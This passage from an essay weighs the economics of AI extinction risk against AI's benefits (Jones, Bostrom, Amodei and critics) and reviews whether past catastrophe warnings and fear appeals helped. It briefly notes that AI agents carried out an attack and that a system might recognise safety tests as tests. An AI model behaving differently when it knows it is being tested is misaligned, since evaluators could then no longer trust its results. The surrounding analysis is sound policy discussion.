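u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g / δ

Here u′(c) is the value of a little extra consumption, so the left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and puts annual consumption per person at about $40,000, so the left side starts at roughly 6. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose by dying and extra money is less useful to them.

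He sets g at 10%, five times the usual American growth rate, and δ at 1%. The right side is then 10, so society should keep using AI until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. How long that takes depends on how quickly extra money loses its value, which economists measure by a number called relative risk aversion. When it is 1 (log utility), every doubling of income adds the same amount to wellbeing, however rich people already are. If today's consumption is 1, the left side equals 6 + ln c:

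6 + ln c = 10, so c = e⁴ ≈ 55

T = 4 / 0.10 = 40 years

Risk of extinction = 1 − e^(−0.01 × 40) ≈ 33%

When relative risk aversion is 2, the left side equals 7c − 1:

7c − 1 = 10, so c = 11/7 ≈ 1.57

T = ln(1.57) / 0.10 ≈ 4.5 years

Risk of extinction = 1 − e^(−0.01 × 4.5) ≈ 4%

The answers differ so much because log utility sets no limit on how good money can make life. With risk aversion of 2, life today scores 6, and no amount of money could raise it above 7. After 4.5 years of AI, the score is already 6.4. Continuing for 40 years would raise it almost to 7, but the one-in-three chance of losing everything would reduce the expected score to 4.7, below the 6 we would have if we never used AI.

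The yearly risk matters just as much, and Jones calls his figures for it "completely made up". The table uses his formula, but its first row is a case he doesn't report.

| Yearly risk of extinction | Log utility | Risk aversion of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 140 years, total risk 50% | 11 years, total risk 5% |
| 1% | 40 years, total risk 33% | 4.5 years, total risk 4% |
| 2% | Stop at once | Stop at once |

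A safer AI raises the total risk because society uses it for longer. The 140-year case is also a good reason to distrust log utility. Incomes would grow more than a millionfold, but hardly anyone would accept a 50% chance of extinction for that when a hundredfold rise would already make everyone rich.

Poorer people have more reason to accept the risk from AI. With risk aversion of 2, a year of life is worth only 2.5 years of consumption to someone who lives on half the American average. If AI carries a 2% risk of extinction each year, an average American should want to stop it at once, while the poorer person should want it to run for about five years, which adds up to a 10% chance of extinction. This assumes that the growth reaches her. If most of it goes to the owners of AI companies, she takes the same risk for a much smaller gain.

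### If AI also makes people live longer

In a second model, Jones treats AI as a single gamble. Society can adopt it and face one immediate chance of extinction, or do without it and keep 2% growth and a life expectancy of 100 years. The table shows the highest risk worth accepting. In the last two columns, AI immediately makes consumption infinite, an extreme case that economists call a singularity.

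| Relative risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost log) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

With risk aversion of 2, even infinite wealth justifies only a 7.1% risk of extinction. Infinite wealth would raise the score from 6 to 7, which would justify a risk of one in seven if incomes would otherwise stay the same. But ordinary growth would bring half of that gain anyway, so the acceptable risk is half as large. With log utility, infinite wealth would justify any risk short of certain extinction, which Jones finds unappealing.

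Medicine changes the answer far more than money does, because each extra dollar is worth less than the one before, while in this model an extra year of life is worth as much as any other. Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy to 200 years, and the added years can directly offset a risk of dying.

The tournament's experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 10%. If we treat these as the risk of the gamble and assume a risk aversion of 2, adopting AI for growth alone would be justified at 3% but not at 10%. If AI also halved the death rate, adopting it would be justified at either risk. So a dispute about AI risk may really be about whether AI will extend lives or mostly make people richer.

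Giving more weight to the distant future lowers the acceptable risk if AI brings no medical gains, since more is at stake. But if AI halves the death rate, it raises the acceptable risk above 90%, because longer lives mean a larger population in every later generation. The apparent conflict with "Astronomical Waste" arises because people there could wait for safety and still have the good future, while in Jones's second model they must take AI at its present level of danger or never have it.

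Jones accepts that safety research might lower the risk, and that waiting could then be best. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, extended the model to include pauses. A correction in August 2025 showed that pausing is the best choice in some cases where the original results had not.

### Surgery or Russian roulette?

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) returns to the question of delay more than twenty years after "Astronomical Waste", this time counting only the people who are already alive. He rejects the comparison between building superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) and playing Russian roulette, and instead compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. Surgery might kill the patient, but without it the disease will kill him fairly soon. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone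 now alive is on course to die too.

He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. At that death rate, people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If launching it carries a probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

x < 97%

Nearly all of this tolerance for risk comes from the assumption about ageing. If AI added only 20 years, the condition would be (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and the limit would fall to 33%.

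Of course, the choice isn't only between now and never. Suppose the risk is 20% today and safety research removes a tenth of it each year. Waiting one year lowers the risk by 2 percentage points. But Bostrom gives people a 2.5% chance of dying in that year (one in 40), and they had an 80% chance of a successful launch to lose, so waiting costs about 2 percentage points as well. The best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to:

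(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

In this formula m₀ is the yearly death rate before AI (1/40), m₁ is the rate afterwards (1/1,400), and r is the continuous rate at which research reduces the risk (about 0.105 when it falls by a tenth each year). On these assumptions, the best waits are:

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months | 8 months |
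| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

Long waits make sense when research moves at a moderate speed. If it is very slow, waiting achieves so little that launching early is better, and only a short wait is needed when it is very fast because the work is soon finished.

Bostrom then makes the model more realistic. The launch moves later if people care less about distant years, since most of the 1,400 years are distant, and earlier if they expect life to be better after AI. He also lets extra years count for somewhat less, because few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining life or kill them immediately. This lengthens the waits somewhat, but most remain short.

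Some people think a person who has reached about seventy has had a full life and gains little from living longer. Bostrom accepts that this view would justify much longer delays, but he thinks people who hold it confuse old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life for excellent health. If people want to keep living even in hospital, they would presumably want to keep living in a young body.

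Bostrom's practical advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly until they are able to build superintelligence, then pause for a few months or years before releasing it. He expects safety research to go fastest during that pause, because researchers will finally have the real system to examine. But a pause is also hardest to keep at that point. A company would have to hold back the most valuable product ever made while its rivals were only a few months behind, as he says they are today.

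Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong. It might come too early and discredit later ones, or move the work to armies and less cooperative countries. Chips could keep improving during the pause, leading to a dangerous jump in AI afterwards. A temporary ban might also become permanent. These are reasons to design a pause carefully, and Bostrom doesn't claim that his models support any particular policy.

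### What a year of delay costs

Bostrom's timing models overstate the danger of short delays. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die in a year, or roughly 0.75% of the population, but the models use 2.5%. People have about 40 years left on average, but far fewer than one in 40 will die next year, because most people die near the end of those years. In the example where a 20% risk falls by a tenth each year, using a death rate close to the real one makes the best wait about ten years instead of eight months. Impatience for a better life would shorten the wait again, but the later models start from the same 2.5%.

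The real death rate also gives a simple test for any proposed delay to superintelligence. If we generously assume that superintelligence would prevent every death from the day it arrived, people who die waiting for it lose the same thing as people it kills. A year's delay is then worth accepting if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points.

If the risk is 0.4%, as the superforecasters estimate, even a one-year delay would be too long, because it would have to remove more risk than there is. On the experts' estimate of 3%, a two-year delay would have to cut the risk in half to be worthwhile. On Ord's 10%, the same delay would only have to cut it by about 15%. Longer delays would be worthwhile if AI prevented only some deaths, or took years to do so. Anyone who also cares about future generations should accept much longer ones.

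Jones and Bostrom both treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 10% of people. The two are equal for someone who cares only about their own survival. But extinction also destroys what people hope to leave behind, including their children's lives, and Jones acknowledges that many people would want to be more cautious about it. The equivalence also makes the 97% figure look much worse. No one would call it a success if an AI that was certain to kill 97% of humanity gave the rest 1,400 years, even though average life expectancy would rise slightly.

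The surgery comparison also leaves out consent. A heart patient decides for himself, whereas a handful of companies would be deciding for eight billion people. Bostrom's analysis suggests that those people would disagree about when to launch, since the old, the sick and the poor have more to gain from an early launch than the young and comfortable. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021), an earlier attempt at the same problem, found that a risk of a few per cent could be a reasonable gamble for humanity, but that selfish people who valued their own survival should accept a higher risk. If so, the people deciding may take more risk than they would if they counted everyone's interests.

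One critic in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* expected people to cite the paper as vague support for speeding up AI, even though its calculation leaves out almost every moral and practical problem. Bostrom replied that he wouldn't endorse this standpoint all things considered, but that it might be part of a more complicated view. Haggstrom is harsher in *Full speed ahead*, where he says that both this paper and an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argue for accelerating AI, which he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

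These critics are right that governments can't decide what to do from the paper alone, since they also have duties to people who haven't been born. But if advanced AI really would cure most diseases, the critics can't dismiss the deaths that waiting would cause. Anyone who recommends waiting should say why the extra safety is worth those deaths.

### Hoping for a cure and asking for a slowdown

Amodei is both hopeful and worried about AI. His 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace" is one of the best-known accounts of how good a future with AI could be, and in January 2026 he published an essay on the dangers. According to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast coming changes*, he warned against both "doomerism" and dismissing the risks. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes him as saying that people were much closer to real danger than in 2023, even though talk of opportunity had become more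 fashionable.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked the AI industry in September to slow down. He still expects that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, so he knows the harm delay can do. But he wanted a slowdown because he had concluded that AI was advancing much faster by helping to build its successors, and because the Hugging Face attack had convinced him that a more capable group of AI agents with similar faults could do catastrophic damage.

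Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers use it well. He saw little point in the pause others proposed in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. His reasoning resembles Bostrom's advice to save the pause for when there is something to study, though Amodei wants to slow down before superintelligence exists. He proposed putting independent evaluators inside AI companies, having companies in democracies agree on limits to the pace of progress, and then seeking agreements with other countries, including China.

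By the test above, a two-year delay would be no worse for existing people than adding about 1.5 percentage points to the risk of extinction. If Amodei is right that the time would greatly reduce the danger, the delay is worthwhile for anyone who puts that danger above a few per cent.

In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejected part of the reasoning behind such tests, the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He believes that careful developers can make the risk very small, so people should ask how to build AI as well as whether to build it. This is a fair criticism of Jones's δ, which stays the same however carefully people behave. But Amodei runs a company that profits from building AI, so he has an interest in believing that it can be safe. He still thinks a full pause is neither feasible nor desirable,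 partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first.

#### Those who think delay costs more

Townhall's *If Whoever Wins AI Wins, Why Are We Preventing It From Reaching Its Full Potential in Healthcare?* (2026) argues that slowing AI could harm patients through late diagnoses and missed discoveries. It counts 1,614 AI medical devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration. Most of the benefit from those devices would remain under Amodei's plan, because he wants to slow the most capable general models, which don't include programs that spot tumours on scans. The objection is stronger for drug discovery, where researchers have begun to use general models.

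The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) adds that large companies can afford to comply with new rules more easily than small ones, so limits might protect Amodei's firm from competition. That is a real danger, and a reason for governments rather than companies to write the rules.

On LessWrong, wolajacy (2026) makes a more thorough case in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, arguing that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate existential risk. Recent progress has depended on enormous investment, and wolajacy thinks investors scare easily. If a pause drove them away, they might not return, and progress would then depend on gradual improvements in computer chips.

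On the same generous assumption, a twenty-year delay would be about as bad for people now alive as a 15% chance of extinction, because around 15% of them would die in that time. But the harm would be that large only if the delay lasted twenty years, and cheaper chips would make it easier to start again. Katja Grace, who led the survey of AI researchers described earlier, thinks people are unlikely to stop for an extremely long time (*Live disagreements with people around me*, 2026). She compares the worry to refusing to let anyone put out the flames when you are on fire, in case you can never get warm again. She thinks stopping AI too much would do only a tiny amount of harm compared with stopping it too little.

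That reasoning is too hasty if only existing people count, since tens of millions of deaths a year are not a tiny loss. It is much more convincing if future generations count as well, because extinction is permanent and a stop to AI development need not be.

#### Those who want a longer delay

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, thinks Amodei asks for too little. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to make superintelligence safe. He thinks it would take many years of slower progress to make the risk very small. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants the United States to pause as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would have the United States resume development,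 but only as fast as necessary to stay ahead.

Lifland and Amodei agree about the value of a good future but disagree about how long safety research will take and whether China would cooperate. China's first response was discouraging. Its state-run Global Times described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. President Trump had also refused to slow down. But later that month the two governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, which suggests that cooperation on safety isn't hopeless.

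### Wise optimism

Michael Nielsen, a physicist who writes about how science works, wants people to be optimistic about technology without ignoring its dangers. In his essay "How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?", he argues that an optimist needs some account of how society will supply enough safety. Markets supply some kinds of safety well. Airlines, for example, have a strong reason to prevent crashes because repeated crashes would drive passengers away. Markets do worse when the harm falls on strangers, as it does with carbon dioxide, and an AI catastrophe would mostly harm people who had never bought anything from the company responsible.

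The talk *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) begins with Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb that the United States tested at Bikini Atoll in 1954. Its designers expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing. The fallout killed people and exposed more than a thousand to serious radiation.

The same kind of mistake could ruin a calculation like Jones's, where doubling the yearly risk from 1% to 2% changes the answer from 40 years of AI to none. It makes sense to find out more about the risk before deciding how much to accept. In one of Bostrom's models, developers do this by testing the system repeatedly, launching soon if it keeps passing and waiting if it keeps failing. A system with a 10% chance of causing extinction passes each test 90% of the time, and one with a 20% chance passes 80% of the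 time, so a few tests can barely distinguish between them. Real tests could be even less informative if the system recognises them as tests.

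## Did past warnings of catastrophe help?

Some warnings of catastrophe have prevented great harm, and others have caused it. Even the successes that Pinker cites against gloom are evidence that warnings can help, since people solved those problems partly because someone had warned about them.

The table puts four questions to seven well-known cases.

| Warning | Was the danger real? | Did people act on it? | Did that reduce the danger? | Did the alarm do harm? |
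|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone loss, from 1974 | Yes | Yes | Yes, greatly | Very little |
| Nuclear fallout, 1950s | Yes | Yes | Yes for fallout, hardly for war | Very little |
| Nuclear war, early 1980s | Yes, with some exaggeration | Probably | Probably | Some loss of trust |
| Missile gap, late 1950s | No | Yes | No, it probably rose | Yes |
| Iraqi nuclear weapons, 2003 | No | Yes | There was none to reduce | Yes, severe |
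| *The Population Bomb*, 1968 | Much exaggerated | Partly | Little, compared with better farming | Yes, severe |
| Y2K, late 1990s | Partly | Yes | Yes, in critical systems | Mostly wasted money |

### Ozone and fallout

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in aerosol cans and refrigerators, would destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut CFC production, which they later banned.

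In *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009) simulated a world without any regulation of ozone-depleting chemicals. In the simulation, the world loses 17% of its ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065, compared with 1980. Ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics falls almost to zero within about five years in the 2050s. By 2060, the radiation that causes sunburn has more than doubled in northern mid-latitude summers.

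In the simulation, production of these chemicals grows by 3% a year, doubling about every 23 years, and nobody ever intervenes. In reality, people would have noticed and acted at some point, so the result measures how bad the danger was but overstates what the 1987 treaty prevented. Acting late would still have done lasting harm, because the main CFCs stay in the air for roughly 50 to 100 years.

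Richard Stolarski, who worked on the simulation, told NASA Earth Observatory that he hadn't expected the Montreal Protocol to work as well as it has. So at least one scientist who was right about the danger was too pessimistic about the political response. The protocol worked partly because only a few companies made CFCs and they could develop substitutes, whereas nearly every industry uses fossil fuels.

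Fallout was a similar case. The Castle Bravo test of 1954 made it famous. Scientists in St. Louis then collected children's milk teeth and found radioactive strontium building up in them. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. France and China refused to sign but eventually stopped too. The physicist Frank von Hippel notes in *Adventures in Nuclear Arms Control* (2021) that nobody has tested a nuclear weapon in the atmosphere since China in 1980.

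The Cuban missile crisis probably also helped bring about the treaty, which came ten months after the crisis had frightened both superpowers. They wanted to ban underground tests too but couldn't agree on inspections, so they banned only the tests whose fallout worried the public. They went on testing underground, and their arsenals grew for another two decades. Public protest faded once there was less fallout, which may have made it harder to reduce the larger danger of nuclear war.

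### The fear of nuclear war in the 1980s

Two alarms competed in the early 1980s, one about Soviet power and the other about nuclear war. The Committee on the Present Danger, a hawkish American group, warned that the Soviet Union was gaining the upper hand. By November 1981, 32 of the committee's members, including President Ronald Reagan, had joined the new administration. Their nuclear build-up, and some officials' careless talk of fighting a nuclear war, led millions of people in the United States and western Europe to fear one. Many of them joined protests or campaigns to freeze the arms race.

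George H. W. Bush later credited the build-up for the arms treaties that followed, saying the government had ignored the freeze campaign and chosen "peace through strength". But the historian Lawrence Wittner interviewed officials from the time and concluded in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament* that they had listened to the protesters. Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, ran a group of officials from several departments to counter the campaign. Congress paid for only 50 of the 200 MX missiles the administration wanted, and demanded serious arms talks in return.

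Wittner's best example is the "zero option", Reagan's 1981 proposal to remove all intermediate-range missiles from Europe. Reagan said it came from "the realities of nuclear politics in Western Europe". Some of his officials supported it as propaganda because they expected the Soviet Union to refuse. But in 1987 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, offered to negotiate on these missiles separately from other disputes. Secretary of State George Shultz thought backing out after years of promises would be "political dynamite", and the two countries signed a treaty that December.

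Notes from the Soviet leadership's meeting in February 1987 record Gorbachev describing his offer as a response to public opinion around the world. These notes are better evidence than later memories. Yet the protests peaked between 1981 and 1983, and the treaty came only after Gorbachev took power in 1985. He told Der Spiegel (2015) that the cost of the arms race had also mattered, and he mentioned the nuclear disaster at Chernobyl. Public fear probably made the treaty easier to reach, but reaching it also required a Soviet leader who wanted one.

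#### A film and a forecast

ABC's television film *The Day After*, broadcast in November 1983, showed a nuclear war destroying Lawrence, Kansas. Craig (2023), in *The Day After*, argues that the film helped cause a "stark reversal" in Reagan's policy. Reagan (1983), in *Diary Entry*, wrote after an early viewing that the film had left him "greatly depressed". But he also concluded that the country had to do all it could to have a deterrent and prevent nuclear war, a view he already held. About eighteen months before he saw the film, he had said publicly that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought".

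The public didn't change its mind much either. In a White House memo titled *The Day After*, Hopkins (1983) predicted that the film could significantly affect public opinion. But Craig told GBH in *Forty years after The Day After* (2023) that the shift was only nominal, since most people already favoured disarmament.

The research on nuclear winter seems to have mattered more, at least in Moscow. Gorbachev said in Salon's *Mikhail Gorbachev explains what's rotten in Russia* (2000) that the scientists' models had been "a great stimulus to us". He was speaking many years later, as the head of an environmental organisation, so he may have exaggerated their importance. But in an interview published by the Reagan Library (1985), Reagan defended his plan for a missile shield by citing scientists who thought nuclear war might wipe out the Earth "as we know it". The plan then became a major obstacle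 to an agreement with Gorbachev, although Reagan said he also wanted to eliminate nuclear weapons.

Some early claims about nuclear winter were too strong. The astronomer Carl Sagan called human extinction a real possibility, but by 1986 other scientists expected the effects to be severe but survivable. Von Hippel told Retro Report that much of the public concluded the danger was exaggerated and they needn't worry about it. An overstated warning may therefore have helped for a few years and then made people complacent about a famine that could still kill billions.

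The world now has fewer than a fifth as many nuclear warheads as it had in the mid-1980s. That makes the worst possible war smaller, even if it doesn't make war much less likely. Many of the cuts came after the Soviet Union collapsed, so anti-nuclear protesters can't take credit for all of them.

### Three alarms that did harm

In the late 1950s, American politicians and intelligence officials warned that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles, far more than the United States. Satellite photographs helped disprove this, and in September 1961 American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 launchers. Although the United States was ahead, it still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union built up its own forces.

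Pinker's claim that this fear set off the arms race of the 1960s is too strong, because the two countries had been competing since the 1940s and President Kennedy kept building after he knew there was no missile gap. But the false alarm made a large build-up popular, and Kennedy would have found it awkward to cancel one he had campaigned for.

Before invading Iraq, George W. Bush said in a speech Pinker quotes that the United States couldn't wait for final proof, which might come as a "mushroom cloud". His argument is close to Jonas's rule that the mere possibility of the worst case is reason enough to act. But international inspectors had been back in Iraq to check since November 2002, and in March 2003 they reported no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme. The United States invaded that month. Its own investigators later concluded that Iraq had ended the programme in 1991. The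 war and the violence that followed killed well over 100,000 civilians.

The biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famines killed several million that decade, far fewer than he forecast. Farmers grew far more food per acre, and families in many countries chose to have fewer children as they became richer and better educated.

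Ehrlich also defended coercion. When an Indian minister proposed sterilising every man with three or more children, Ehrlich thought the United States should have offered to help. During India's state of emergency, the government sterilised about eight million people in one year, many of them by force or under threat of losing their pay or housing. China's one-child policy, which began around 1980, led to forced abortions.

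Ehrlich's book didn't cause these policies by itself. India had run a family planning programme since 1952, and Chinese officials relied on their own scientists' projections. But those officials shared his fear that population growth would bring disaster, and they used it to justify treating people in ways they would otherwise have found hard to defend.

### The Y2K bug

The economist John Quiggin writes in *Y2K* that "everyone claimed victory" when computers around the world kept working on 1 January 2000. People who had repaired computers said the repairs had worked, and sceptics said little had ever needed repair. The world had spent perhaps $500 billion on the problem. Pinker's $100 billion is the usual estimate for the United States alone.

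In *The Y2K scare*, Quiggin (2005) argues that most of the money spent preparing for Y2K was wasted. Italy's official Y2K body didn't meet until February 1999, and the country worked only on its most critical systems. Eastern Europe did almost nothing. Neither had serious trouble, and neither did the many small businesses and schools that hadn't prepared.

But Italy had done more than it seemed. Umpleby's *Why the Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly* (2001) reports that multinational companies had been working with Italian utilities without anyone telling the government. When the national coordinator began to check, the utilities told him the problem was already fixed. In Russia and Ukraine, the systems that monitored nuclear reactors weren't ready in the spring of 1999, and American and European organisations helped local engineers repair essential equipment.

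*Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, adds that countries that started late could copy solutions from those that started early. Some set their clocks back or ran equipment by hand. The committee also found that 32 countries had officially reported no incidents, although journalists had found some in those countries. Its chairman, Robert Bennett, thought many people abroad had been too embarrassed to report their problems, according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*. But they can't have hidden anything very large, such as a national power cut, because people would have noticed.

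Small businesses are a better test than Italy because fewer of them had outside help. Most seem to have waited until something broke and then fixed it. That supports Quiggin's view of ordinary office computers but is weak evidence about power grids, where a failure could kill people before anyone repaired it. Quiggin accepts this. He would have repaired critical systems thoroughly and left most others until they failed.

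Tests late in 1999 also suggested that the danger was smaller than people had feared. Experts had expected 2% to 3% of the chips built into machinery to fail, but the tests suggested 0.001%. Quiggin thinks managers had little reason to cut back, because they risked blame or a lawsuit if they skipped repairs and something broke, but could say the repairs had worked if they overspent. The Senate committee judged the spending justified, but it had been urging people to prepare for almost two years. According to Slate's *Was Y2K a Waste?*, nobody had done a proper evaluation by 2009.

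### Why a warning that works looks false

If people heed a warning and prevent the disaster, nothing happens, which is also what happens after a false alarm. Sociologists call this a self-defeating prophecy. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a danger is real, and that a real danger causes a disaster nine times in ten if people ignore it but only one time in ten if they take precautions. (The numbers are invented.) If no disaster follows, the chance that the danger was real is:

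With precautions: 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.50) ≈ 47%

Without precautions: 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.50) ≈ 9%

When people take precautions and nothing goes wrong, that is almost no evidence that the danger was imaginary. The absence of a disaster is strong evidence when nobody took precautions, which is why so much of the argument about Y2K concerns places that did little to prepare.

Pinker compares the people who repaired computers for Y2K to a man who sells elephant repellent and cites the absence of elephants as proof that it works. The comparison is unfair when people have observed the danger. Scientists measured the damage to the ozone layer and traced it to CFCs before the ban took full effect, so their case didn't rest on the later absence of a disaster.

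The same excuse doesn't work for *The Population Bomb*. India had a record wheat harvest in 1968, the year the book came out, using high-yield seeds that agronomists had introduced several years before. Earlier fears of famine may have encouraged their work, but the book came too late to explain the harvest. Anyone who says that a warning prevented a disaster should be able to name what people did differently because of it.

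### Why survival proves so little

People can take little comfort from having survived every predicted apocalypse, as an example shows. If 500 civilisations each had a 90% chance of dying out per century and another 500 each had a 1% chance, about 50 of the dangerous ones and 495 of the safe ones would remain after a century.

Philosophers disagree about what a historian in one of these 545 surviving civilisations should conclude. Some say that her civilisation is probably safe, because 495 of the 545 (91%) are. Others say that only survivors can ask the question, so she was certain to find that her civilisation had survived, and she should still put the chance that it is safe at 50%.

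Even if the more optimistic philosophers are right, survival rules out only very high risks. If someone thought extinction risks of 2% and 0.1% a century were equally likely, surviving one century would raise her confidence in the lower risk from 50% to only about 50.5%. A 2% chance of extinction each century is still a very good reason to worry.

This problem mainly affects judgements about extinction. It affects judgements about nuclear war much less, because a nuclear war would probably leave billions of people alive to record it. Even for extinction, fossils help, because palaeontologists can count species that died out. Pinker says a typical mammal species lasts around a million years, which implies a natural extinction risk of roughly 1 in 10,000 per century. That is reassuring about asteroids and volcanoes, but it doesn't cover dangers that people create.

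We can often learn more from near misses than from survival. In September 1983, two months before ABC showed *The Day After*, a Soviet early-warning system reported an American missile attack. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. If we counted only whether a nuclear war had happened, 1983 would look like a safe year.

### Does it help to name a remedy?

These seven cases can't show how often warnings help, because they are famous for ending in treaties, wars or ridicule, and the list leaves out warnings that people ignored and forgot. Only the ozone case has a detailed model of what would have happened otherwise. For Y2K, a rougher comparison is possible with places that prepared little.

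Past warnings can help test whether a warning does more good if it includes a specific remedy. Warnings about ozone called for an end to making certain chemicals, and warnings about fallout called for an end to certain nuclear tests. In the 1980s European protesters carried banners against three particular kinds of missile, and on the night Reagan announced the zero option, one of his officials joked that the idea had come from those banners. The film *The Day After* offered no remedy and changed few minds.

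Von Hippel saw how useful a specific proposal could be when he visited Moscow in April 1986 with politicians who wanted the Soviet Union to continue its pause in nuclear testing. Evgeny Velikhov, a leading Soviet scientist, immediately asked him, "Got any ideas?" Von Hippel said he knew people interested in monitoring the Soviet test site, and Velikhov suggested inviting them.

But the harmful warnings also came with remedies, such as building missiles, invading Iraq and sterilising the poor. The remedy for Y2K was very specific. Naming a remedy seems to make people more likely to act, whether or not they should.

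The harm done by the remedy matters more. If Molina and Rowland had been wrong, people would have paid somewhat more for refrigerators. Y2K repairs wasted money but hurt few people. In Iraq and India, people who had no say in the decision lost their lives or their chance to have children. Before acting on a warning, it makes sense to ask who will suffer from the remedy if the warning turns out to be false. Replacing coal with clean energy would save lives even if the climate warmed less than expected, because coal smoke also kills people. If the danger from advanced AI turned out to be imaginary, a war to stop a rival country from building it would kill people needlessly, as the Iraq war did.

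## Does fear or hope make people act?

In the historical cases, people seemed more likely to act on a warning when it came with a remedy. Psychologists' experiments mostly support this idea. Frightening messages usually move people a little in the recommended direction, and they seem to work better when they include advice on what to do. Hope can also make people act, but people who picture a wonderful future without considering the obstacles tend to put in less effort. Most of this research is about health, and much of it measures what people say they will do, which is often more than they do.

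### Frightening messages

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined experiments from 127 articles, with 27,372 people in 248 separate samples. In a typical experiment, one group saw a frightening message about a danger such as smoking or HIV, and another saw a milder message or none. Researchers compared the groups' attitudes, intentions or behaviour.

On average, people who saw the frightening message ended up 0.29 standard deviations closer to what it recommended than the comparison group did (d = 0.29). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who saw the message was closer to the recommendation than about 61% of the comparison group. The effect is small, but useful for a message that takes a few minutes to read.

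| Experiments included | Average effect (d) | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.29 | 248 |
| Message says that people can act, or that acting will work | 0.43 | 92 |
| Message says neither | 0.21 | 154 |
| Message recommends doing something once | 0.43 | 82 |
| Message recommends doing something repeatedly | 0.21 | 166 |
| Topic is the environment or society | 0.24 | 13 |
| Very frightening message compared with a moderately frightening one | −0.05 | 21 |

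Frightening messages had about twice the effect when they assured people that they could take the recommended action or that it would work. Messages without this assurance still helped a little on average, although some theorists had predicted that they would backfire. The two rows cover different experiments, so other differences between them might explain part of the gap.

Making a moderately frightening message more frightening had no additional effect on average. That result is based on only 21 samples, so a modest effect in either direction is still possible.

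These averages combine behaviour with attitudes and intentions. For behaviour alone, messages had a clear effect when they stressed both how bad the harm was and how likely it was to affect the reader (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.63). Messages that stressed only how bad the harm was may not have changed behaviour (−0.08 to 0.42). Warnings about human extinction are usually of this second kind, because they describe the worst possible harm but rarely persuade readers that it is likely to happen to them.

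The evidence has other gaps. Researchers measured the outcome within a day of the message in about 80% of the samples, although the effects were no smaller on average in the few samples measured after more than two weeks. They checked whether people felt afraid in only 71 samples, so anger or disgust may have caused some of the effect. A later review, *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, covered 54 articles and found that frightening messages generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies it covered measured behaviour, and it found that adding a frightening message made no difference to how many people got a tetanus vaccine.

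Dolores Albarracín, who worked on the 2015 analysis, advises against relying on fear alone. According to Medical Xpress' *Fear-based appeals effective at changing attitudes, behaviors after all* (2015), she thinks training people in the skills they need will usually work better.

### Climate doom in 63 countries

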